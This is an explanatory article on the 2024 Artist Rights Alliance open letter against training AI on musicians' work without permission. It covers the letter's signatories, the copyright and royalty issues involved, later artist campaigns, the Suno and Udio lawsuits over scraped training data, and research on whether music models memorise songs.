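# The letter from some 200 artists against training AI on their music

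## The letter, who wrote it and what it asked

On 2 April 2024 the Artist Rights Alliance (ARA), an artist-led American non-profit, published an open letter about artificial intelligence in music. More than 200 musicians and musicians' estates signed it. They accused large companies of training AI models on their work without permission and asked technology firms to pledge not to build or use music tools that replace human artists or deny them fair pay.

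The letter is part of a wider dispute over AI music generators, models that produce finished songs or audio from a text or audio prompt. Suno, the best known, returns a complete song within seconds of a user typing a request (Lazarus, 2026). It opened its web application to the public in December 2023. By July 2026 it had attracted over 100 million users, had 2 million paying subscribers, and had been valued by investors at $5.4 billion. AI-generated music has also reached the charts. Xania Monet, a fully AI-generated act, appeared on a Billboard chart and won a record deal worth millions of dollars (Walker, 2026). Suno and its competitors built their models from vast numbers of songs that people wrote and recorded. As of June 2026, it was still far from settled whether this was lawful (Fortune, 2026).

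### The organisation and the signatories

The Artist Rights Alliance (ARA) dates to 2013, according to Owsinki (2020). The singer-songwriter Rosanne Cash was one of its founders. At the time of the letter, its board included John McCrea of the band Cake, the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt and the producer Ivan Barias, according to its press release, *200+ Artists Call on AI Developers, Tech Platforms Not to Devalue Music* (2024).

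The group was fighting over streaming income well before it took up AI. In 2020 it was campaigning for an Artists' Bill of Rights and against a merger of Liberty Media with the radio company iHeartMedia. MusicRow (2020) quoted McCrea's complaint that technology companies prospered while musicians earned "micro-pennies per stream". Much of the 2024 letter repeats that complaint, with AI as the new cause.

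Also in 2020, ARA set up a Music Council of well-known artists, including Jason Isbell, Emmylou Harris and Sheryl Crow. Isbell and Crow both signed the AI letter. Board and council members give interviews and lend their names to bills the group supports, according to *Artist Rights Alliance Adds Notable Talent To Board Of Directors* (Anderson, 2024). ARA is an advocacy group, not a union or a collecting society, which licenses songs and collects royalties for many songwriters at once. It can therefore gather signatures but cannot pull anyone's music from a service.

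The letter's signatories come from nearly every part of popular music. They include Billie Eilish, Katy Perry, Nicki Minaj, Chuck D, Kacey Musgraves, Pearl Jam, R.E.M., Norah Jones, Stevie Wonder and Smokey Robinson. Many of the best-known signatories are American, but not all. The British trade paper Music Week highlighted Robert Smith of the Cure, Sam Smith and The Last Dinner Party, while Music Business Worldwide's *Billie Eilish, Metro Boomin, and more tell tech platforms* (2024) mentioned the Colombian singer J Balvin and the German singer Kim Petras. Axios' *Top musicians among hundreds warning against replacing human artists with AI* described the letter as one of the strongest joint positions the music industry had taken on AI.

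IPJoin's *200 artists and songwriters sign letter of termination of unresponsible use* mentions the estates of Bob Marley and Frank Sinatra in its summary. Their presence makes sense because the letter is partly about imitation, and a cloned voice can be used to release songs after the singer has died. HYBE, the South Korean company behind the group BTS, was also on the list at first. Music Business Worldwide noted that HYBE's name was removed after publication but gave no reason.

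Nearly all the signatories journalists named are stars, while the hardship the letter describes is mostly that of working musicians "just trying to make ends meet". Readers can hold this against the signatories or see it as the reason for having stars sign, since a letter from 200 session players would have received less press coverage.

### What the artists alleged

The signatories wrote that AI, used responsibly, has "enormous potential to advance human creativity" and could give fans new experiences, but they did not define "responsibly". Rolling Stone India's *Billie Eilish, Metro Boomin, Nicki Minaj Join Hundreds Condemning Unlicensed AI Music* noted that Universal Music Group and the Human Artistry Campaign, an industry coalition, had taken a similar position. As an example of AI music made with the industry's permission, the article cited Dream Track, a 2023 YouTube experiment with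 Universal and Warner Music Group, two of the three major labels. Dream Track turned text prompts into songs in the cloned voices of Charli XCX, Demi Lovato and other artists.

The artists objected to what "some platforms and developers" were doing. Their first charge was that "some of the biggest and most powerful companies" were using their work to train AI models without asking.

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, using a large set of examples. For a music generator, the examples are recordings, usually paired with text that describes the style or gives the lyrics. In a common design, software first compresses each recording into a sequence of codes much shorter than the raw sound wave. The model then predicts each code from the text and the codes before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts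 the parameters slightly to make the same error less likely. After enough repetitions, the model can produce a new sequence from a prompt alone, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound. Other systems start with noise and learn to remove it step by step.

A developer has to copy recordings to train a model on them, and that copying raises copyright issues. The trained model does not store the recordings as files, though it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training material. Outsiders often cannot tell which recordings a developer copied. Suno, for example, does not disclose its dataset.

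Any recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody and words) and one in the sound recording (a particular recorded performance of them). For example, Dan Navarro, who joined ARA's board in August 2024, co-wrote "We Belong", which Pat Benatar made famous. The songwriters and their publishers usually own the copyright in a composition like this. A record company usually owns the copyright in the recording, unless the artist has kept it. If another singer covers the song, that creates a second sound recording of the same composition.

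A licence is permission from a rights holder to use a work, usually for payment. A developer who wanted permission to train on Benatar's track would need one licence for the composition and another for the recording, and quite possibly neither would come from Benatar. So the signatories' phrase "our work" often described music whose copyright belongs, at least partly, to someone else.

American law also allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, under a rule called fair use. Courts apply it case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

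Training AI on music without permission is not automatically unlawful, because it may be fair use. The music industry held in 2024 that any company training a generative model on existing music had to get permission first, for songs, recordings and anything else containing an artist's voice or likeness, as Complete Music Update reported in *200+ artists sign letter urging tech companies to stop using AI* (2024). The British trade publication added that the law was still a grey area.

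Complete Music Update also noticed that the artists made no specific allegation against any platform. They named no company, and the passages that the press quoted contain no evidence that anyone had trained on a given song. But Universal and several other music publishers were already suing Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, over copyrighted lyrics, according to Rolling Stone India. The letter's sentence about training is a broad accusation that is hard to check, so it is better evidence of what musicians believed in April 2024 than of what any one firm had done.

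Complete Music Update read the letter's passage about the "biggest and most powerful" companies as a worry about video platforms that might be developing their own AI audio, which users could put behind their clips in place of commercial music. The phrase hardly fits Suno, the company a reader in late 2026 will think of, which was then a start-up whose web application was less than four months old. Universal was in open conflict with TikTok over AI audio, among other things. Its licence for about 3 million recordings on the app had run out on 1 February 2024, and about 4 million songs from its publishing arm followed on 1 March, by Music Business Worldwide's count. Universal had told its songwriters that TikTok would not promise to keep their songs out of its AI training and had an incentive to favour AI recordings over licensed ones. That was one side's account in a pay dispute, but it shows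 what the industry was talking about in the weeks before the letter.

The artists separately objected to imitation, writing of a "predatory use of AI to steal professional artists' voices and likenesses". In voice cloning, a developer adapts a model to recordings of one singer, and the model can then render other melodies in that singer's voice. Berger (2024) opened her report on the letter with comic examples, TikTok videos in which SpongeBob covers "Summertime Sadness" and Shrek sings "Eye of the Tiger".

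Copyright protects songs and recordings, but not the sound of a voice. In the United States, voices are protected mostly by the right of publicity, a person's control over the commercial use of their own identity, which is largely a matter of state law. Tennessee had just strengthened its version with the ELVIS Act, which added voice to the features it protects. Imitation and unlicensed training are therefore separate charges, and a generator might depend on unlicensed recordings without ever producing a recognisable voice. In its press release, the Artist Rights Alliance said that deepfakes and voice cloning already attracted plenty of scrutiny, and it instead emphasised unlicensed training to make "copycats" and the use of AI sound to dilute royalties.

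The artists wrote that companies were aiming to replace human work with "massive quantities" of AI-made sounds and images, and that these would "substantially dilute the royalty pools" from which artists are paid. A royalty pool is the money that a streaming service sets aside for rights holders in a given period. Most services divide it pro rata, so a track with s of the S total streams earns s/S of the pool.

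Suppose the pool for a month is $1 million, the service counts 200 million streams, and one singer's track accounts for 1 million of them. The track earns $5,000. The next month AI tracks bring in another 50 million streams while the pool stays the same. The singer's track still has its million streams, and it earns $4,000. It loses that money even if none of the singer's own listeners ever plays an AI song, because everyone's subscription goes into the same pot. (Real contracts are messier, with minimum payments and separate money for recordings and compositions.)

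The formula also shows where the claim could fail. A track that nobody plays takes nothing out of the pool, so even a large number of uploads does no harm unless people, or bots posing as people, stream them. The pool also usually rises with the service's revenue. If AI music attracted new subscribers, P would grow along with S, and the singer might lose less or nothing. The size of the effect has to be measured, and the signatories supplied no figures.

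Royalties can also shrink for reasons unrelated to shares of a pool. A video platform that supplies its users with machine-made background music needs fewer licensed tracks, so it pays rights holders less. The phrase in ARA's press release, "dilute royalty obligations", fits this kind of loss somewhat better than a smaller share of a pool. Either way, the artists predicted "a race to the bottom" in the value of their work, a forecast nobody could have checked in April 2024.

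### What they asked firms to promise

The signatories asked AI developers, technology companies, platforms and digital music services to stop using AI to "infringe upon and devalue the rights of human artists". They also asked them to pledge not to develop or deploy any AI music technology, tool or content that would "undermine or replace" the creative work of human songwriters and performers, or that would "deny us fair compensation".

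The letter's published versions differ on who should take this pledge. Axios and Complete Music Update quoted a version that addresses the same four groups as the first request. The passage in ARA's press release addresses only digital music platforms and music-based services. Music Business Worldwide printed both in the same article without comment. The narrower wording would cover a streaming service but arguably not a general AI laboratory that trained a music model. The broader version is the better guide to what the artists wanted, since the first request names AI developers in either case.

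The pledge concerns what a product does to artists and does not mention training. This gives different results from a test of how a company got its data. A firm could license every recording it uses, pay well for them, and still break the pledge by selling a generator whose songs replace human bands on playlists. Dream Track raises a milder form of the same difficulty. The singers had agreed to it, but the pledge contains no exception for tools that artists have agreed to, and it is debatable whether a song in Charli XCX's cloned voice replaces Charli XCX.

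Suppose a firm trains on unlicensed recordings to build a program that separates the vocals from the drums on old tapes. The letter's accusation about training fits this firm exactly. The program doesn't replace any songwriter or singer, so whether the firm breaks the pledge depends on the clause about fair compensation. The firm breaks it if using recordings without paying counts as denying artists fair compensation, but not if the clause covers only what a tool does once it is in use. The first reading seems more natural, given how the signatories wrote about training elsewhere in the letter. But they did not state it explicitly, so a company lawyer could argue for the second.

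The remaining terms are just as open to interpretation. Drum machines arguably replaced some drummers, and "undermine" could cover almost anything that makes music cheaper. The artists set no standard for fair pay and named no one to judge it. ARA's executive director, Jen Jacobsen, told Axios that the group was not thinking about legislation and wanted its "technology and digital partners" to work with it. That may explain the loose drafting, since the letter reads as an invitation to agree on a principle.

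### What the press made of it, and when

Some coverage misstated the artists' accusation or their requests. Rolling Stone India combined the two in its opening, which said the artists were calling on AI companies to stop training on their music without permission, though the article gave the pledge correctly further down. Axios said the artists objected to training "without compensation", but they had written "without permission". These are different grievances, since a firm can pay for music whose makers never agreed to its use. Berger wrote that the artists were pleading with technology platforms to "monitor" AI's infringement on the creative arts, which is milder than either of their requests.

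The local news site Gettysburg Connection gave the loosest version of the demand. Its article *Recording artists push back against AI’s growing influence* listed "the use of artists' catalogs to train AI models" among the practices that the signatories wanted firms to halt. It did not limit this to training without permission, so, read literally, the demand would rule out even a model whose developer had licensed all the music.

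The shorthand has some basis. If training without a licence infringes copyright, as the music industry maintained, then a request to stop infringing covers it. But if the courts hold that such training is fair use, the request would no longer cover it, while the pledge's meaning would not change. ARA's later conduct also suggests that it never wanted all training to end. In May 2026, a report posted by the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross (2026) described a recent campaign by Merritt, by then ARA's co-chair, to urge AI companies to seek licensing deals and partnerships.

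A second problem with the Gettysburg article is that it has no date and reads like fresh news. But it credits Axios as its source, says artists had backed the No AI FRAUD Act, a federal bill against AI fakes, "earlier this year", and describes the ELVIS Act as recently adopted. Members of Congress introduced the bill in January 2024, and Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act that March. ARA's press release is dated 2 April 2024, and *Fortune* ran Berger's report the same afternoon. News and web searches found no separate ARA letter from August 2026. Two other open letters did appear in 2026. The first, in February, opposed Suno by name; Merritt signed it, and Music Business Worldwide reported on it. The second, in June, was from 31 music organisations to record labels and publishers, and AXS TV covered it in *31 Music Groups Warn Labels and Publishers to Stop Misusing Artist Rights*.

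## The artists' case against unlicensed training

Musicians who oppose unlicensed training tend to combine three arguments. They hold that they have the right to withhold their work and voices (consent), that firms profit from music they never paid for (fairness), and that the products compete with the people whose recordings were used to make them (substitution). A licence would resolve only some of these complaints, so it helps to consider them separately.

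### Three arguments

Anyone who wants to sample a record or put a song in a film has to ask the owner and pay, and the music industry worked this way for most of the last century, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). The owner can also refuse at any price. Artists want the same consent rule for AI training. "None of us have a say in it," Kate Bush complained of a British plan to relax the law, in FLOOD Magazine's *Damon Albarn, Kate Bush, Annie Lennox, and Over 1,000 Other UK Artists*.

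The complaint is stronger for voices, because a record company may own a singer's recordings but has a much weaker claim over her voice. At a public event at Duke University, the host, Misha Angrist, used Suno to produce a song in the style of one of his guests, Tift Merritt, the ARA board member. The song sounded eerily like her, according to Duke University's *Musicians Marc Ribot and Tift Merritt Join to Discuss the Growing Tension*.

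Songwriters have never had a complete right to refuse the use of their songs. In the United States, anyone may record a cover of a released song without the songwriter's permission by paying a royalty at the rate set by law. Artists can answer that a cover credits the songwriter and earns them money with every copy, while training does neither. That seems partly right, but it addresses credit and money more than consent.

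Ed Newton-Rex, a choral composer, has argued that unlicensed training is unfair. He founded Jukedeck, an early AI music generator, and later ran the audio team at the AI company Stability AI, but resigned because the company held that training was fair use. He told The Guardian that AI developers need people, computing power and data, and that they may spend a million dollars on an engineer and a billion on a model while expecting the data for free. Complete Music Update's *1000+ music creators back statement calling unlicensed AI training “major, unjust threat”* (2024) repeated the remark.

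Suno's accounts fit his description. An investor presentation that Billboard obtained in November 2025 listed $32 million for computing and $2,000 for training data, a ratio of 16,000 to one, according to Complete Music Update's *Suno is a feral pig rampaging through a well tended garden*. The ratio slightly overstates the gap because the $32 million also covers generating songs for users, but no plausible split would close it.

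It is harder to decide what is fair for one musician than for all of them. Suno would have no product without the tens of millions of songs, but removing any one of them would hardly change the model, so a songwriter cannot point to a definite sum that Suno earned from a particular song. Tiffany Red, who wrote "Replay" for Zendaya, asked Planet Money "where's my cut?" of a settlement between a label and an AI company, but there is no agreed formula for calculating her percentage.

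Some sympathetic critics think musicians should not rest the fairness case on copyright at all. Verso's *Labor not property* argues that artists should base it on their labour instead. The distinction might matter to a session drummer, who may own no copyright in a recording even though her playing is in the training data as much as the singer's voice.

The artists also object that Suno's output substitutes for their music. In "Say No to Suno", the open letter of February 2026, the signatories argued that the phonograph, the cassette and streaming copied and distributed musicians' work, whereas Suno scraped the work and then began "competing against the very works exploited". The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message Directly* (2026) reprinted the letter in full. The contrast slightly oversimplifies the history, because synthesisers took work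 from string players and distributed none of their music. But synthesiser makers did not need the string players' recordings, at least before sampling, and the artists see the use of recordings to build a competing product as what is new about AI music generators.

Competition alone would be a weak complaint, since every new band competes with the old ones. The artists must also argue that musicians supplied the training material for their own replacements without agreeing to it, and they need evidence that musicians are being replaced. Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer* reports that when Newton-Rex made the case at a Washington forum in 2025, most of his figures came from illustration, graphic design and freelance writing. For music, he mentioned film-makers who planned to use AI music in all their future projects.

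### What a licence would settle

If every AI music firm paid for every recording it used, the fairness argument would mostly become a dispute over the price and how much of the money reached the people who wrote and played the songs.

Licensing would only partly resolve the objection about consent, because the copyright owner who sells the licence is often not the musician. The Council of Music Makers, a group of five British organisations of artists, songwriters, producers and managers, said in 2024 that both developers and labels must get "explicit consent" from the music-makers themselves. AXS TV reported that the 31 organisations that wrote to record labels and publishers in June 2026, including ARA, demanded the same. Buying a licence also does not undo a firm's earlier copying without permission. Complete Music Update argued that a licence may excuse past scraping legally but cannot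 make it morally right.

If AI companies licensed their training data, their music would still replace musicians' work almost as much. Newton-Rex told the Washington forum that companies which license their data "will reach exactly the same point" and end up with models just as capable. If so, a licensed generator can produce as many songs as an unlicensed one, and a film-maker who wants cheap background music will not hire more composers because the training data was paid for. A licence may limit where the songs can go. It also brings in money that may offset some losses, but not for musicians who have no recordings to license, such as a 19-year-old just starting out, who would still face the competition.

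Artists who care mainly about fairness should welcome a good licensing deal, but those who fear being replaced by AI have little reason to. Later campaigns have split in roughly this way.

### How the demands changed

In October 2024, six months after the ARA letter, Newton-Rex organised a one-sentence statement. Its signatories described "the unlicensed use of creative works for training generative AI" as "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" and said that it "must not be permitted". They included ABBA's Björn Ulvaeus, Radiohead's Thom Yorke, and Robert Smith, who had also signed the ARA letter, according to the Associated Press' *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024). Complete Music Update counted more than 15,000 names a day later, over 1,000 of them from music. The total was close to 50,000 in 2025.

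Newton-Rex's statement made a clearer and narrower demand than ARA's. It left out the promise not to replace human artists, so a company that licensed all its data would satisfy it. Newton-Rex had a practical interest in limiting the demand to licensing, because his non-profit, Fairly Trained, certifies AI models whose developers had permission for the copyrighted work they used.

He next turned to the British government, which was considering an opt-out system that would let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner told them not to. On 25 February 2025, more than 1,000 artists, including Kate Bush, Annie Lennox and Damon Albarn, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of 12 recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Together, the track titles read "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". According to Music Business Worldwide's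 *Damon Albarn, Kate Bush among 1,000+ artists to release silent album*, the campaign called opt-outs "near impossible to enforce" and a heavy burden, especially on new artists. These objections are understandable, since a song may appear on hundreds of sites its writer does not control, and an unsigned singer has no legal department to write to every developer.

The Human Artistry Campaign, which the American record industry started, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" on 22 January 2026. Around 800 artists, writers, actors and musicians signed it, according to Sato's *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future* in The Verge. *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (Complete Music Update, 2026) reports that the signatories praised AI companies that had reached "licensing deals and partnerships" and called on the rest to do the same. They wrote that "it is possible to have it all",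 meaning both fast-moving AI and respect for creators' rights.

The campaign's launch text, which the New York musicians' union printed in Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), adds that creators must keep a right to opt out of training. The British plan also offered an opt-out, but it let developers train on any work whose creator had not objected. The campaign would require developers to get a licence in every case, and creators could still refuse. The organisers also appealed to AI companies' self-interest, warning that if musicians can no longer afford to record, developers will have to train models on machine-made songs, and the models will get worse. That is speculative, since developers can keep the old recordings.

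By January 2026 Universal and Warner had already signed deals with AI music firms, so a campaign with record-industry roots was asking for the kind of deal its members had begun to make. "Say No to Suno", published a month later on the blog Music Technology Policy, was much less accommodating. It had only seven signatories, including the heads of two musicians' organisations and the musician David Lowery, and named no separate organiser. They asked other musicians to refuse to deal with Suno, and they wanted AI services to "preclude mass distribution of slop". Complete Music Update pointed out that they did not address Warner's licence with Suno or the licensed model Suno was promising. A licence would not have met their objection to the volume of music produced by Suno's users, which the letter put at 7 million tracks a day.

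The slogan "Say No to Suno" spread, and on 3 June 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, which had recommended licences in January, flew it on a banner over an investors' conference in Santa Monica. Suno announced more than $400 million in new funding the same day, according to The Trichordist.

On 12 October 2026 United Musicians and Allied Workers, or UMAW, went further than any of the others. The American group made three demands:

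- Everyone in the industry, from software developers to retailers, must label generative AI music.
- "Streaming platforms must not accept GenAI tracks."
- Congress must pass the Living Wage for Musicians Act, which would require direct payment to human recording artists, "and only human recording artists".

UMAW invited others to co-sign but gave no number of signatories.

UMAW described the music it wants banned as "fully created by AI systems trained, without consent, on preexisting work". If that is a definition, the ban excludes songs from a fully licensed generator, and UMAW has asked for much less than it seems to. If the phrase only describes how today's generators were made, the ban covers licensed output too. The second reading fits better with paying only humans, since that rule would apply however a model was trained. UMAW concedes on its petition page that the definition is "a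 moving target", but a streaming service would need a fixed one, especially for the many songs that are part human and part machine.

These campaigns had different organisers and were not one movement changing its mind, but the order of their demands makes sense. While no AI music firm had a licence from a major label, nearly everyone in music could support asking for licences. Once major labels began granting them, musicians who feared replacement had to ask for something else. UMAW's ban on AI tracks is closer to ARA's original pledge than anything Newton-Rex requested.

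### What the search tool showed

In June 2026 Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic, added music to AI Watchdog, a free tool for searching collections of training data. A musician types in a name and gets a list of matching tracks.

Musicians were furious to find their songs in AI training data. "Jus checked and music AI has trained off 238 of my songs," the singer SZA wrote on Instagram, and said she was certain some were unreleased. Paste's *Artists speak out against their catalogs being used to train AI* (2026) reported that the producer Kenny Beats (Kenneth Blume) accused Suno's staff of "stealing from countless struggling musicians". Less famous musicians found their songs too. The Berlin artist Hainbach had 151 in one dataset, according to CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026). One More Shot AI's *20 Million Songs Exposed in AI Training Data* quoted a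 breakcore producer with about 10,000 followers who found 138, nearly everything she had released, and described the tool as a database of "the music used by Suno and Udio".

The tool searches four datasets that circulate among AI developers and together cover more than 21 million recordings. Reisner described them in The Atlantic's *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*. Three are lists of links to YouTube or Spotify, so developers have to download the audio separately. The largest, with 12 million tracks, comes from LAION, a German non-profit that says it released the list for research and warns against commercial use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*. Only the Free Music Archive collection, with a little over 100,000 tracks, includes audio files.

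A match therefore proves that a track, or a link to it, is in a collection that developers have downloaded thousands of times, but not that any company trained on it. Ross (2026) reported in *Artists can now check whether their music has been used* that the tool carries a warning about this and a note that some datasets hold several copies of the same work. SZA's 238 matches may therefore represent fewer than 238 songs. The evidence is better for the Free Music Archive, because Google has written about training on it and Stability AI has used some of its tracks. Nobody outside the companies knows who used the other three.

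Finding no match proves even less, because the tool covers only the four datasets a journalist could find by following research papers and data-sharing sites, and companies have others. Google trained a model in 2022 on 44 million tracks, about twice as many as the tool covers. CDM also pointed to Google's statement that it built its Lyria 3 music model with material that YouTube's terms of service, among other agreements, allow it to use. Google has not confirmed that this includes ordinary musicians' uploads, but if it does, a song could be in Lyria's training data without appearing in any public list.

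SZA's search results don't show that Suno trained on her songs, but she was probably right that it did. The best evidence is the company's 2024 statement to a court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. That almost certainly covers the released songs of a star like her.

SZA also alleged that AI music disproportionately imitates Black artists, whom she called "the easiest to steal from". The tool cannot test this, because a list of tracks does not show which of them most influenced a model's output.

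The search quickly led the publisher of Sleeping-DISCO-9M, a dataset of about 9.7 million commercial tracks, to take it down, and its accompanying paper was also withdrawn, according to OkayAfrica. Developers who had already downloaded copies presumably still use or store them.

### Musicians learn from records too

Newton-Rex rejects the argument that companies should be able to train models on music without a licence because musicians can learn from other people's records without one. He said in Washington that artists have learned from each other for centuries and that this is "part of the social contract of being a creator". But he denies that the contract extends to companies that scrape everything they can and use it to build a competitor.

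His reply is most convincing on copying. The guitarist has usually bought the record, paid for a subscription or sat through the adverts. Reisner found that developers download songs from YouTube and Spotify with automated tools, some of which bypass logins and advertisements. The US Copyright Office made a similar point in a 2025 report on AI training. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup* (2025) summarises its argument that learning does not excuse every kind of copying by humans, and that a student may not copy a library's books to avoid buying or borrowing them. A person who ripped 12 million tracks from YouTube to study them would be in trouble too, so treating the model like a human student does not obviously help the company.

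Models also sometimes reproduce music they were trained on. In November 2025 a pair of ice dancers competed to an AI-made song containing the line "Every night we smash a Mercedes-Benz", from the New Radicals' 1998 hit "You Get What You Give". Record companies suing Suno have produced dozens of examples, including a Suno track closely resembling Michael Jackson's "Thriller". Suno's chief product officer has said that such reproductions "should not happen". Human songwriters also copy songs by accident, and sometimes lose lawsuits over it.

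The scale of AI training can matter even if it is only a difference of degree. LAION's collection would take 91 years to play through. Music law already treats the same act differently according to its reach, so a radio station needs a licence to broadcast a hit that anyone can sing in the kitchen for free. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new exclusive right to license AI training, on the grounds that machines process works much faster and more cheaply than people do. The proposal also implies that musicians may not be able to rely on their existing rights.

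Competition is the weakest part of the artists' reply. Keith Richards learned from Chuck Berry's records and then competed with him. Artists can say that the Rolling Stones were only one band, that they owed Berry royalties for recording his songs, and that they sent listeners back to the originals. A generator does none of this by default. But the digital-rights group Public Knowledge objects to treating competition from new works as a copyright harm at all. Its *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office’s Report on AI* argues that, on that theory, "copyright stops being about copies and starts being about competition". Musicians may still have a good case for protection from machine-made rivals, but they would have to base it on labour or cultural policy.

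CDM replies differently, arguing that these models only predict patterns and do not learn as people do. This argument is weaker because CDM's writer, a musicologist, admits to not being a brain specialist, and because a company could accept it and still ask why training a model to predict patterns needs a licence when a musician's practice does not.

The objection is strongest on style. If a human singer studied Merritt's albums and wrote a new song in her manner, Merritt could not claim to own the style. Angrist arguably got the same thing from Suno, apart from the likeness of the voice. But he needed no skill to get it, and anyone else with an account could request another such song.

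## The case made by AI music companies and by musicians who use AI

The companies base their defence on style, where the artists' case is weakest. The major labels sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024 for copying recordings to train their models. In its reply that August, Suno (2024) told the court that nobody owns "the recognizable sounds of opera, or jazz, or rap music". Both firms said that a model learns what songs in a style have in common and does not keep the songs, and that its output is new. They also said that their tools let people without musical training make music.

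### Learning patterns and making new songs

Suno said its software analysed tens of millions of recordings and derived statistics about them, such as how a pop song is usually built and how drumming differs between country and hip-hop. It said the resulting model was "not a library of pre-existing content" from which a program pastes samples together. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) shares much of Suno's wording but is more categorical: "The model does not store copies of any sound recordings."

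Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, made the argument more plainly on the day of the filing. Shulman (2024) wrote in *The Future of Music* that training resembles "a kid learning to write new rock songs" and that "learning is not infringing". He added that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also train on the open internet. That is a poor defence, since music publishers were already suing Anthropic for doing so.

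The claim that the output is new depends partly on an unusual rule in American copyright law, which lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording as long as they do not copy the actual sounds on it. This rule allowed Taylor Swift to re-record her old albums when someone else owned the original recordings. The labels have therefore alleged only that Suno infringed their recordings by copying them for training, not that the songs it produces infringe them.

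But the rule covers sound recordings and not compositions, and an entirely new recording can still copy someone else's tune. The labels had typed the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" into Suno and received a song with the same chorus rhythm and a similar melody. Suno replied that hundreds of recordings of the song exist, so the result did not prove that it had used Universal's. It added that the shared features belonged mostly to the composition, which two other companies owned. That is a reasonable defense against a record label, but it would be harder to use against Chuck Berry's publisher.

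Both firms said they had taken precautions. Suno refuses requests that name an artist and scans uploaded audio for commercial recordings, while Udio said it blocked copyrighted lyrics and filtered out songs that sounded too much like an existing singer. Misha Angrist still got a song from Suno that sounded eerily like Tift Merritt.

The firms also accused the labels of using copyright to avoid competition. Their lawyers pointed out that musicians in the 1930s feared records would put them on the "human scrap heap", that leaders of the American musicians' union voted to ban synthesisers in the 1960s, and that a branch of the British union voted to ban drum machines in the 1980s. The bans look silly now, but the lawyers did not say how many of the worried musicians kept their jobs. The accusation fits the labels, which by Suno's estimate control over 75% of the recordings Americans listen to,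 much better than it fits a songwriter with a few thousand listeners.

### Music for people who cannot play

The companies' most sympathetic examples are individual users. Suno described a man who set his grandfather's poetry to music and a rapper who recreated his old voice 35 years after a car crash damaged his vocal cords. Udio cited a former musician who had lost the use of his hands but could make songs again. The poet Telisha Jones uses Suno to make the songs of Xania Monet, the AI act with the record deal.

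Critics often answer that typing a request is not making music. Shulman weakened his case in January 2025, when he said on a podcast that most people do not enjoy most of the time they spend making music. Many musicians would say that the hours of practice are the point. But that is a poor reply to a man who cannot use his hands, and musicians can make their case without denying that he benefits.

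They can reply instead that his benefit does not depend on unlicensed training. If Ed Newton-Rex is right that licensed models can be just as good, a firm could have paid for the music and offered the same tool. Suno's latest model, v6, supports Newton-Rex's claim. Suno says v6 is more capable than its earlier models, although it trained v6 on different data that included licensed music and excluded recordings from Universal and Sony. Suno could still argue that it needed the earlier models to learn how to build v6, or that no label would have licensed an unknown start-up in 2023.

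### What Suno and Udio trained on

For years Suno and Udio said little about which recordings they had used. Udio's executives spoke of the "best quality music that's out there", which Sony Music's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes as an example of evasion. In their 2024 answers, both firms told the court that their data probably included the labels' recordings and that the case was not a "whodunnit". Suno said it had used essentially every decent music file on the open internet while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like".

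Udio and Suno admitted more in 2026. In its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 29 April, Udio acknowledged taking audio from YouTube for training. On 1 September, Suno (2026) admitted the same and named the tool it used, YT-DLP, a free program for downloading video and audio. Suno's 2024 answer had named no source, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* pointed out.

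Suno repeated the admission on 20 October in its reply to a second suit, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). Suno denies breaking the law and pleads fair use. The remark about paywalls may have been literally true, since YouTube is free to watch, but few readers would have guessed from it that Suno was using a downloading tool on YouTube.

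A security breach had already exposed some of Suno's source code in July. The code listed more than 113,000 hours of audio from YouTube Music, 152,000 hours of other YouTube audio, 17,000 hours from the lyrics site Genius and 12,000 from the streaming service Deezer, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Hack Exposes Massive Scraping of YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media. Suno said the code was outdated. The four sources total about 294,000 hours, or about five million songs at three and a half minutes each, so they probably account for only part of the tens of millions of recordings Suno has described in court.

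Sony learned through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, how many audio files Udio had trained on. In June 2026 it asked the court to make the number public (Sony Music, 2026).

### Whether the models store songs

Udio's statement is true of audio files. But a model's parameters can encode a particular song well enough for the right prompt to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

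Arithmetic partly supports the companies. Suno does not publish the size of its model, but a research model with 2 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Ten million three-minute songs take up about 30,000 gigabytes as ordinary MP3 files. A model of that size cannot hold more than a tiny fraction of them, so most of what it learns has to be general. However, 4 gigabytes is enough space for over a thousand MP3s, so a model could still have memorised some hits.

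Few developers measure how much their models memorise, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025) did so in *YuE*, a paper on an open model of the same name that turns lyrics into songs. For each of 1,200 samples, they gave the model 30 seconds of a song from its training data along with the original lyrics, then used software that recognises cover versions to compare the output with the training songs. Even the most similar 1% of pairs were much less alike than known covers are, and they concluded that YuE generates original content.

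This is reassuring about typical output but less so about rare copies. The developers seem to have compared every output with every training sample, which makes 1.44 million pairs, so the top 1% contains 14,400 pairs. If YuE had copied 20 songs outright, those copies would barely have shown up in the distribution.

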